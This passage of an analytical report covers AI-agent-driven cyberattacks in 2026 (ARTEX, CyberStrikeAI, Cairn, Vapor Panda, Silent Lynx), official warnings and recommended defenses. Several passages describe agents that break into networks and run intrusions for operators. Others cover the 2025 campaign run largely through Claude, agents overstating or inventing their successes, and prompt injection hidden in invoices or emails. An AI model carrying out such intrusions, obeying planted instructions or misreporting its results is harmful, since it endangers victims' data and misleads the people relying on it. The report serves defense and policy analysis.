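- CLOSEDQUORUM is automated, and Talos analyzed its code, but without a known victim it isn't a real attack.
- Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed two real campaigns in Latin America. The attackers in one of them hit a transportation organization as well as ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. They ran their own copies of NextChat, a program for chatting with language models. An attacker who asks a chatbot for advice has help from AI, but that doesn't make the attack automated.
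- Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reported on October 21 that the security company Symantec had found an agent designed to carry out a whole attack without human intervention. What a program was designed to do and what it achieved against a victim can be quite different.
- Raghuprasad (2026), in *NIK C2*, described another attackers' server system with built-in AI on October 29. Talos had observed it "in the wild", meaning outside a laboratory. In its basic idea it resembles CyberStrikeAI, which also combines a command server with a language model.

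By October 30, AI-run intrusions were common enough that Google treated them as a category. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave guidance on ARTEX and similar frameworks three days before Kaspersky published its report.

Even so, Kaspersky may well have been the first to publish such a detailed timeline of an attack that used an agent framework. Its report follows one intrusion from the manual break-in until the attackers reached the administrator accounts, while earlier reports mostly describe campaigns, tools or selected episodes.

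Claims to be first are common in this field and usually depend on a qualification. Anthropic called the case it reported in 2025 the first of its kind, and the Paul, Weiss law firm memo *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* says this meant the first documented "at this scale". Talos used "first reported" for CLOSEDQUORUM. Each company can be right about its own category. Kaspersky's timings would be just as useful if its report had not been the first.

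### The victims and the motive

The published accounts don't list the countries involved, and it isn't clear how many institutions the attackers targeted or breached. "Educational institutions" could mean large universities, secondary schools or a ministry's training college, which differ greatly in the data they hold and how well they can defend it. The timeline comes from one incident, which may not be typical of the others because Kaspersky may have chosen it for having the most complete records.

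The locations of the known victims may reflect where Kaspersky has customers as much as the attackers' choice of targets, since the United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024. The same operators could have attacked American universities without Kaspersky noticing. The known victims therefore don't establish that the operators had a special interest in Africa or Latin America.

The motive is also unclear. The attackers exported a database, which could serve several purposes. Student and staff records contain names, addresses and identity numbers that criminals can sell or use for fraud. A spy might want research, or information about particular students and academics. Attackers can also use a university's network and email accounts to approach other targets, because people tend to trust messages from a university.

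In the South Korean case, the attacker revealed a financial motive by asking an AI tool where hackers sell stolen data. No comparable evidence has become public for the attacks in Africa and Latin America. The two-week pause doesn't help much in identifying the motive, since either a criminal with many victims or a patient spy could have left the network alone for that long. The office schedule suggests that somebody treated the attacks as a job, but criminal groups also keep regular hours.

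The operators may have chosen their victims with little strategy, breaking into whatever they could and deciding afterward what it was worth. The known entry point was a database server, and attackers who search the internet for weak servers often find them at schools and universities, which tend to have many computers and small security budgets.

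## Government warnings and advice to defenders

The FBI issued its alert on ARTEX on November 13, two weeks after CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda. Over the next three weeks, British, Italian, Swiss and American agencies published further warnings, none about ARTEX alone. The later warnings also relied more on cases the agencies had seen themselves.

### From one tool to many

The FBI's November alert, drawn largely from published research, lists ten sectors that attackers had targeted with ARTEX: financial services, government, technology, defense, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. Education isn't on the list, and the alert wouldn't have covered the attacks in Africa and Latin America anyway, because those attackers used CyberStrikeAI. Security teams that already followed the companies' blogs would have found little new in the alert. It was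 more useful to everyone else because it collected several companies' findings under the FBI's name, which the managers of a hospital or a law firm would recognize.

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that organizations "across multiple sectors" were reporting incidents, but doesn't name the sectors. The warning seems to be based at least partly on the agency's own cases, since an incident handler co-wrote the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

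The British agency's main addition was to treat ARTEX as replaceable. It called ARTEX the predominant framework for now, named five others (Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon), and remarked that "different tools come and go". A defense that only recognizes ARTEX stops working when the attacker switches to Cairn, while fixing the underlying weakness works against both. The agency calls these tools "agentic offensive frameworks", meaning agent frameworks used for attack, a term Google had used in a title in October.

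Italy's national cybersecurity agency, the ACN, issued its warning the same day. According to Sky TG24's *Cybersecurity, come proteggere le aziende dagli attacchi hacker AI* (2026), the ACN described new automated, extremely fast attack campaigns and gave six rules for securing infrastructure. Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) reports that the agency's incident response team described agents that could compromise numerous systems within a few hours.

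The ACN addressed its advice to companies and public bodies in general. *L’IA agentica accelera il cybercrime. Il monito dell’Acn a imprese e PA* (Conte, 2026) describes the agency's technical measures as a way to reduce "technical debt", the outdated systems and postponed repairs that build up in any large organization. The agency's director, Andrea Quacivi, told chief executives and senior officials directly that this debt could now be fatal and that they had to clear it at once. Security staff often know which systems are out of date but can't approve the money to replace them, so it made sense to address the people who can. Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026), which reported his appeal, also describes traces of AI agents in attacks in Italy, so the warning was probably based partly on domestic cases.

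Switzerland's agency, also called the NCSC in English, announced its first confirmed cases on November 24 too. Its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes attacks on organizations and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. The attackers gained access in every attack the agency knew of.

Within eight days, the agency had confirmed attacks on ten institutions in four sectors, three of them successful, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026), published on December 2. At one university, the attackers took data on about 8,000 users. If the ten include the November cases, the earlier phrase "every attack" covered at most three institutions.

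The agents probably hadn't become worse in a week. An organization that has lost data has a strong reason to call the authorities, while one that blocked an attack may not know an agent was involved until it reads a public warning about what to look for. Early official counts are therefore likely to overstate how successful the agents are.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, dated November 30, 2026, that it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving such frameworks. The incidents occurred at civilian federal agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organizations.

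CISA's report of "numerous" incidents is stronger evidence than the FBI's November alert because CISA handled the incidents itself. But "numerous" could mean 15 or 500, and an incident isn't necessarily a successful break-in. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). The article also lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, and at the FBI, but it doesn't establish that AI agents were involved in any particular one.

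CISA named five frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. Only the first three are also on the British list. ARTEX's documentation cites Cairn. Greig writes that Amazon had reported Cairn's use against several universities in Asia, and that Google had seen it in intrusions at American aerospace companies.

The agencies' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they draw on one another. Canada's cyber agency contributed to CISA's alert, which refers readers to the FBI, the British and Canadian agencies, Google and Microsoft. Canadian officials also said they had dealt with incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to privileged cloud access in under three hours. Microsoft described some of Storm-0940's intrusions in almost the same way, and the Canadians may have been referring to the same intrusions. If they were describing separate cases,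 they have given official support to a figure that otherwise comes only from Microsoft.

The FBI issued the last of the warnings, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), as a public notice on December 5. It calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" and adds law enforcement to the list of sectors under attack. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the FBI uses the phrase "super intelligence" because an executive order directs agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

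This time the FBI cited "reports made to the FBI and FBI investigations" as its basis for distinguishing ARTEX from other frameworks. It said the wider wave of attacks had begun by October, although its November alert had traced the misuse of ARTEX back to August. The FBI did not explain the later date, which may refer to the cases it knows first-hand.

### The recommended defenses

CISA says the frameworks don't change attackers' methods or the weaknesses they look for, so most of the advice is long-standing. Agents mainly affect how soon an organization that ignores it will be harmed.

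CISA's first recommendation is to take systems off the internet where possible and to install security updates promptly on the rest. Vapor Panda's agents entered one pharmaceutical company through a weakness in an internet-facing system and took over part of another through a service that required no login. The attackers in the Kaspersky case started from a database server. Such gaps used to go unexploited partly because human attackers didn't have time to look at everything. Agents do have time, but they still can't attack systems they can't reach.

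Updates only close flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. In one of the university attacks, the hackers using Cairn allegedly discovered a flaw that had no fix, according to Amazon's findings as reported by Greig. Taking a system off the internet helps protect it even from flaws like this.

The FBI recommends starting with weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems or sensitive data, rather than simply working down a list of flaws sorted by severity. No large organization can fix everything at once, and agents quickly combine several minor mistakes into full control of a network. For example, a forgotten test account might open a shared folder that contains an old document with an administrator's password. Each of these flaws might rank low on a severity list, but together they lead to the administrator's account, and fixing any one of them would block that route.

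The intrusion at the Greek government body shows most clearly why organizations should replace old keys and passwords. The agent relied on keys that had been stolen or leaked years earlier. If the organization had replaced them, the attackers' archive would have been useless there, however fast the agent worked.

The FBI recommends credentials that expire quickly and permit only a specific task for accounts that programs use to sign in to other programs. People tend to forget these accounts because nobody signs in to them by hand. A stolen credential that expires after an hour is of little use later, though an intruder who still has access to the system that issues credentials may be able to obtain new ones.

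CISA also recommends sign-in checks that resist phishing, the practice of tricking people into giving up their passwords. One common check uses a small physical key that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. Such a check would have protected the accounts Storm-0940 tried to enter even if the group had guessed a password correctly. CISA also wants older sign-in methods removed, since many accept a password alone.

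These checks would have helped ConnectWise's customers much less, because the backup service signed in without an employee present to use a physical key. They wouldn't have helped much against the old keys at the Greek body either. Limiting what each account and supplier can reach is better protection in such cases. A thief with a backup product's credentials could probably still read the mail it copies, but tight permissions can keep the thief from changing other accounts or creating new ways in.

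At one of the pharmaceutical companies, control of a cloud account let the agents run commands on thousands of machines. CISA advises organizations to divide their networks into separate parts, so that an intruder who controls one still has to break into the next. An agent may get through faster than a person would, but each boundary gives defenders another chance to stop it.

The FBI has paid particular attention to neglected systems. In November it wrote that ARTEX "excels" at finding weaknesses in systems that get less care than an organization's main applications, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, old services, and programs that different departments built for themselves. A human intruder with limited time tends to start where success seems likely, but agents search exhaustively, so they also find forgotten systems, such as a portal that a sales team set up years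 ago. In December the FBI asked organizations to inventory all such systems. Organizations have to do this first because they can't monitor servers they don't know they own.

Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to list machines that lacked security software. Organizations can also make this list for their own machines and install the software where it is missing.

The FBI recommends that a person approve any payment or change to records when an organization uses AI tools. These tools may read emails or invoices from outside, and an attacker can hide instructions in such a document and trick the tool into obeying them. Public accounts of the two campaigns don't describe this kind of attack. The danger is real, but for a school with an exposed database server, securing that server is more urgent.

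Britain's NCSC says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. This is encouraging for organizations that already have a security team, but catching up would take a lot of work and money for those that have postponed it for ten years.

### Noise against response time

Agents are easy to notice because they try many things, fail often and try again, and each failure can leave a record, as Storm-0940's failed logins did. The FBI calls this traffic "forensically noisy" and says it may set off alerts, but adds that defenders have little time to respond before the attackers reach their goal.

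Suppose an alarm goes off 10 minutes into a three-hour intrusion. The employee on call needs 20 minutes to understand it, an hour to reach a manager who can authorize disconnecting the server, and another hour to get it disconnected. That leaves half an hour to spare, which the team could easily lose if the manager is asleep. The same team would have had plenty of time to stop an intruder who needed three days.

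To shorten the delay, CISA tells organizations to decide in advance who may isolate a system, and to approve and test the steps for doing so. In the example, this would save the hour spent looking for a manager. The FBI goes further and recommends automating the most important steps, such as canceling stolen credentials and cutting off affected machines, with people reviewing them afterward. The response could then start within seconds of the alarm.

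Automatic isolation can do harm because alarms are often false. At a hospital, a false alarm could cut staff off from a server with patient records. It seems sensible to automate steps that are easy to reverse, such as forcing a user to sign in again, and to leave drastic ones to a person who already has permission to take them. A small organization with nobody on duty at night has a stronger case for automating more.

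Defenders can follow the FBI's advice without relying on another AI. A fixed rule that locks an account after a burst of suspicious activity is much simpler and easier to test than an autonomous AI defense. David Chismon, one of the British authors, has said that ideas for autonomous AI defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on, according to Martin, and that AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

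Software that blocks actions immediately doesn't need a long warning, and there is some evidence that it works against agents. In its November alert, the FBI lists attempts to spread to domain controllers, the servers that manage a network's accounts, and says that security software on the machines blocked the attempts.

Defenders also have to tell important alarms from the rest. CISA recommends collecting records from all systems in one protected place and watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. The FBI suggests organizations run automated tests against their own networks, since occasional tests by humans are a poor measure of how well a network would withstand agents. The automated tests will set off many of the same alarms as an attack, so the people watching the alarms need to know when one is running.

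Britain's NCSC warned that future frameworks could prioritize stealth, Martin reports. A quieter agent would probably have to make fewer attempts or spread them out, which would give defenders back some of the time they have lost.

Defenders also have more time at some stages of an intrusion than at others. In the Kaspersky case, an organization that checked its alarms only once a day could still have caught the attackers during the weeks before the final hour, when they moved quickly.

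Companies that investigate break-ins told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, according to Greig. An organization that looks for an investigator only after an attack may therefore have to wait, which is a good reason to arrange one beforehand and to practice preserving evidence, as CISA advises.

The FBI also wants to hear about attacks sooner. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that FBI director Kash Patel promoted a six-step approach called Countershift on December 1, partly to simplify reporting. The Swiss figures illustrate why reporting matters, since the authorities' understanding of the attacks changed considerably once they knew about more of them.

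### Action against those responsible

The FBI announced no arrests or charges with its December 5 notice and didn't say who was responsible, according to Skinner. The official warnings mostly tell potential victims how to protect themselves. CISA's alert doesn't mention China or any other foreign government, even though CrowdStrike and Microsoft had both linked major ARTEX campaigns to China. This may be because the alert is meant to help defenders, who can use the same defenses against spies and thieves.

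The South Korean police opened a formal investigation into the bank attacks in October. Charges would require identifying the attackers, which is difficult because they disguised their internet addresses. If they are in China, an American indictment would be unlikely to lead to a trial, because the United States and China have no extradition treaty. An indictment could still make travel risky for them and make public evidence that is now secret.

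A case against the toolmakers would face other problems. The owners of both tools withdrew the free versions, and ARTEX's developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, according to Greig. Penetration testing is legal, and a prosecutor would ordinarily need more than the publication of a testing tool to show that its developer meant to help criminals.

AI companies can close attackers' accounts faster than courts can act, but attackers can switch to another model. If attackers are using a stolen key, canceling it would stop the charges to its owner but interrupt the attack only until they found another key.

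## How much the AI agents changed

The agents did very different shares of the work from one campaign to the next. Three campaigns have enough published detail to compare on five points:

| | Vapor Panda | Storm-0940 | Educational institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | The operator | Presumably the operator | The operator |
| First entry | Agents, sometimes with keys the operator supplied | Stolen supplier credentials, at ConnectWise's customers | People, by hand |
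| What the agents decided | Commands, and which route to try next | Unclear, though agents explored accounts and changed privileges | Commands after entry |
| Speed | Up to 1,500 commands an hour | Under three hours to privileged access in some cases | Three to four days to administrator accounts |
| Confirmed harm | Intruders active in nine organizations | Lasting access at "many organizations" | Stolen passwords and a copied database in one reconstructed case |

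The agents had the least effect on the choice of targets. A framework could pick targets itself, but spies want access to particular ministries rather than whichever network is weakest.

The agents' role in gaining initial access varied the most. Vapor Panda's intrusions at two pharmaceutical companies are the best evidence here that agents can find a way into a network on their own.

The speeds measure different things, so they don't show which group was fastest. The table also leaves out the clearest harm to individuals, the theft of data on more than 67,000 people in South Korea. That attacker used AI coding tools as well as ARTEX, so it is hard to say how much of the damage was due to ARTEX.

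### Few people, many intrusions

CrowdStrike and the FBI both argue that agents let a small team run many intrusions at once and let less skilled attackers do more. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE (*Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes*, 2026) that the company had tracked about 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days, more than in the whole year before. Some of the increase may be due to analysts getting better at recognizing agents. Meyers also described an intrusion in which an agent working for a group called Vault Panda ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds.

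But intruders could be very fast without agents. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) put criminals' average "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another, at 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest case took 27 seconds, which sounds more like a prepared script than a model reading results and deciding what to do next.

A better argument for the strong reading is that agents can save the operator's time. An operator working eight hours a day can handle 48 networks a day if each takes ten minutes. If the agents keep getting stuck and each network takes two hours, the operator can handle only four, which is not much better than working by hand. Nobody has published how much time Vapor Panda's operator spent on each target, though CrowdStrike may be able to estimate it from the transcripts.

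### Can agents make up for a lack of skill?

On October 21, CrowdStrike published research on four previously unreported groups that had used AI agents between May and August. All four had left their servers open to the internet, so the researchers could see from the records which models the groups used and for what. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarizes the results from a WIRED article.

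Two of the groups had sophisticated software around their models. One, which worked in Spanish and English, targeted Argentine health care and compromised at least 15 organizations. CrowdStrike saw evidence that the group stole medical records from at least one of them. The other group worked in Chinese and broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia.

The other two groups were less skilled and used simpler, publicly available software, but they also broke into systems. The Indonesian-speaking group, the least sophisticated of the four, compromised several Indonesian government domains, one in Bangladesh and some private targets. The Russian-speaking group, which seemed to be after money, compromised multiple targets.

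CrowdStrike concluded from the simpler groups' success that token costs, rather than engineering difficulty, are the main obstacle to running such campaigns at scale. The groups almost always used older models, which fits this conclusion. CrowdStrike also warned that low-skilled hackers were likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026).

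The research is good evidence that people with modest skills can use agents to break into organizations, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't have done so before. Amateurs have been breaking into badly maintained government websites for decades, and some of these compromised domains may be similar cases. To test whether agents made the groups more capable, researchers would need a record of their earlier attacks, but nobody had reported on the groups before.

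The conclusion about engineering effort has a similar problem. All four groups succeeded, so studying them can't show what stopped the people who failed. Many others may well have failed at the engineering before they got far enough for CrowdStrike to notice. Simple software is also an imperfect sign of low skill, since an expert may choose it to save trouble.

Research on the two Latin American campaigns shows how AI might help a struggling attacker. In an April 2026 intrusion, Unit 42 saw an attacker repeatedly fail to copy sensitive data and then find a workaround. In the other campaign, the attackers tried nine versions of the same tool within two hours, where many beginners would have given up much sooner. Unit 42 believes that language models supplied the fixes. However, it inferred this partly from the trial and error and from numbered files, which people also create when they write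 drafts themselves.

Cisco's Talos group had more direct evidence, because it studied prompt histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using AI to develop attacks and find software flaws. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* calls AI "a true force multiplier" in some attackers' hands.

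If AI multiplies what attackers already have, experienced groups gain more from it than beginners do. Vapor Panda's intrusion at the Greek government body fits this pattern, because the agent relied on old stolen keys that a beginner wouldn't have had. The Indonesian-speaking group better fits the idea that AI supplies skill people lack. Both effects could be real. The first would mean more intrusions at ministries and chipmakers, and the second would mean more at schools and small companies.

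### Familiar methods

On a cautious reading, attackers are doing much the same things as before, only faster. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reviewed research released around the Black Hat security conference in August and found that phishing, stolen credentials, exposed services and badly configured systems remained central risks. In one set of completed investigations, 75% involved problems with who could sign in or what they could do afterward.

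Dekel and Fakterman (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a later study of campaigns in which autonomous agents automated intrusions. The agents used standard tools and left distinct traces, which should help defenders recognize them. British and American officials agree that ordinary security practice would prevent most of what they have seen.

Meyers, CrowdStrike's main spokesperson for the strong reading, also accepts the facts about technique that support the cautious one. Bot Mutiny reports that he said the four groups had used no new exploits and had targeted preventable weaknesses. A human was still visible behind the attacks.

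Those facts may not hold for long. THE Journal also covers NOVA, an autonomous system that Palo Alto Networks built to find software flaws. In two months it analyzed 3,915 open-source projects and confirmed 14,090 flaws, 99.4% of them previously unreported. Palo Alto Networks sells defenses, but attackers can search the same public code. Amazon's account of the university attacks with Cairn, in which the hackers allegedly found a flaw that had no fix, may be an early example of attackers finding new flaws this way.

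### What the disagreement is about

If 20 of the 1,000 houses on a street are unlocked, a burglar with time to try 50 doors will find one open house on average, while a burglar who can try all 1,000 will find all 20. The second burglar uses the same technique, and locked doors would have prevented every burglary, but there are 20 times as many victims.

Both readings describe the present situation correctly, but they differ over what to expect next. If most organizations respond by securing their systems, as the official advice more or less assumes, the speed that attackers gain from AI will soon be worth little. If many can't afford to, or don't know which of their systems are exposed, the number of break-ins will stay high. This seems more likely for the next year or two, because organizations with forgotten servers and no security staff can't fix years of neglect in a few months.

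The other disagreement is about the human operator. The cautious reading is that attacks still need someone who knows what to look for, and that the number of such people is limited. The strong reading is that the operator is more like a supervisor, whose job shrinks with each new model. A transcript of a person giving instructions doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show what the agents would have done without those instructions. They might have found another route within an hour or made no progress all night.

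### The 2025 campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's report of November 2025 described an earlier campaign, run largely through Claude, by a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had 30 identified targets across North America, Europe and parts of Asia, according to OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*. KnowTechie reports that the group stole sensitive data from four victims, and that Anthropic said the US government was not among the successful targets.

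Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI performed "80 to 90 percent of the campaign". People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points. The percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on what one counts. An agent issues so many commands that it could easily do 90% of the work by volume while a person made every important choice. The number of decision points is more informative. It comes closest to a published measure of an operator's workload, though it omits how long each decision took.

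Security researchers criticized Anthropic's report because the company had published no internet addresses or file traces that other defenders could use to check its account. Futurism saw the incident as more evidence of "glaring holes" in AI companies' safeguards. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people who wanted favorable regulation of scaring the public with dubious studies. Anthropic itself had acknowledged that one weakness in the attacks was that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up.

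The criticism about missing evidence was fair, but the broad claim has held up well. Within a year, several companies had described similar attacks, some with transcripts. Check Point found that ARTEX's agents still reported successes they hadn't achieved.

The division of labor in 2025 was already close to Vapor Panda's, with people making the key decisions and a model doing most of the rest. The bigger change by autumn 2026 was that more people could attempt such attacks. The 2025 group had built its own system around Claude, and Anthropic could close its accounts. A year later, anyone could download a finished framework and connect it to any of several models.

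### Silent Lynx

Hackers linked to other countries also use AI agents. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an espionage group called Silent Lynx. The Singapore-based security company CloudSEK found one of the group's servers exposed, with more than a dozen gigabytes of stolen documents, hacking tools and records of an AI agent's activity.

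The operator used Hermes, an open-source agent, mainly with DeepSeek's models, and gave it instructions in Russian, sometimes from a phone. The agent helped the operator do reconnaissance, collect data and remove traces of the intrusion. CloudSEK doesn't appear to credit the agent with the first break-in.

The group did serious harm. It had extensive access to the network of Tajikistan's national railway from at least mid-August to early October. The group used one railway employee's credentials to sign in to the platform that Tajikistan's ministries use to exchange official documents. It took thousands of documents that the Defense Ministry had received or processed in 2026, along with information on more than 100 government organizations. It also compromised a server for a forestry program in Uzbekistan.

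One employee's login gave the group access to far more than the railway's own files, which is an old kind of security failure. The agent may have collected the documents faster, but a patient person with the same login could have downloaded them too.

CloudSEK has medium confidence that Silent Lynx has ties to Kazakhstan, partly because of the use of Russian and test connections from a home internet provider there. Neither clue connects the group to the Kazakh government. The case also suggests that using DeepSeek is not a reliable sign of Chinese attackers, since an operator anywhere might choose it for its price.

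The operator had to configure Hermes to act as a hacking expert, which suggests that an agent made for other purposes can do some of the same work as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. If so, attackers would still have plenty of other tools if those two were removed from the internet.

### Which attacks become public

Much of the best evidence comes from attackers who failed to secure their own servers. They include Vapor Panda, Silent Lynx, the attacker in South Korea, all four groups in CrowdStrike's October research and the hackers whose prompts Talos studied. Unit 42 calls such mistakes the most reliable way to track less experienced attackers who use AI.

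Research that depends on these mistakes will miss careful attackers. They may be using agents more effectively, or they may have decided that agents are too noisy for their work, so the hidden cases aren't necessarily worse. The sample probably contains too many beginners, which would make AI look more important to unskilled attackers than it is. But experienced groups such as Vapor Panda make the same mistake.

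Agents also leave better evidence than people do. A person typing commands doesn't usually write down the reason for each one, but an agent framework records its steps. If an attacker leaves a server open, investigators can reconstruct much more of the attack when an agent ran it.

Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic is unusually open about this. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity the company has found. Failed attacks are less likely to get a report of their own. The cloud security company Aviatrix describes one exception, a campaign driven by DeepSeek against more than 460 systems. Many of the attempts failed because the targets' configurations didn't match what the attacks needed, and there were only three confirmed breaches, less than 1% of the systems targeted.

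### Who benefits from the alarm

Security companies see these attacks most closely, but they also make money from the fear of them. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said on CNBC on December 2 that the threat environment was "probably the worst that I've seen in my career". *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Kurtz also spoke of business "tailwinds". CrowdStrike's quarterly revenue had grown 28% to about $1.58 billion, and its shares had risen 22% in a week. Its product for securing AI agents had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in its first year.

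*George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Kurtz's keynote at the company's September conference similarly discussed the threat of hacking by autonomous agents, then argued for giving defenders advanced AI, which CrowdStrike was setting out to sell. SiliconANGLE's interview with Meyers came from the same event, and its publisher disclosed that it was a paid media partner but said sponsors had no editorial control. Unit 42's analysis of the Latin American campaigns likewise ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products that protect against them.

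CrowdStrike's findings could still be true even though it has a commercial interest in them. Demand for its help does seem to be very high. Kurtz said that customers without an existing contract had to wait for help after a break-in, and the strain is also visible in the company's accounts, where the profit margin on professional services fell from 24% to 16%.

The interest is a reason to look closely at how the companies define their terms. Kurtz said that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike tracked in the previous month were "AI-assisted", which could mean anything from a fake email written by a chatbot to an intrusion run by agents. He also said that people were using 12,000 different versions of ARTEX. ReversingLabs found only 11 families of forks among the samples it examined, so the 12,000 are probably individual copies, many of them nearly identical.

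CrowdStrike's most striking figures tend to come from interviews, including the 26 adversaries, the 1,500 commands an hour and the claim about almost half of all attacks. Its written report on Vapor Panda gives the more modest figure of nine confirmed victims. The written figures deserve more weight, since a company has more time to check them and usually explains what they mean.

### No attack without AI to compare

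None of these cases has a matching attack carried out without agents. A fair test would give two equally skilled teams the same kind of network, the same starting access and the same goal, and let only one team use agents. Researchers could run it on a practice network and repeat it with beginners, which would also help settle the argument about skill. Real intrusions differ in too many ways to compare fairly. This is true even of Storm-0940's password guessing and its ConnectWise attack, because the group had stolen credentials only for the ConnectWise attack.

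The next best test would be to compare a group with its own past. Vapor Panda, Storm-0940 and Silent Lynx were all breaking into networks years before ARTEX existed. The comparison would have to use confirmed break-ins, because investigators rarely saw the failed attempts in earlier years. CrowdStrike could publish how many organizations Vapor Panda is known to have entered in a typical 11-day period before October 17. Nine would be a large increase if the usual number was one, but if it was six, the agents changed much less than readers might assume from the figure of 200 targets.
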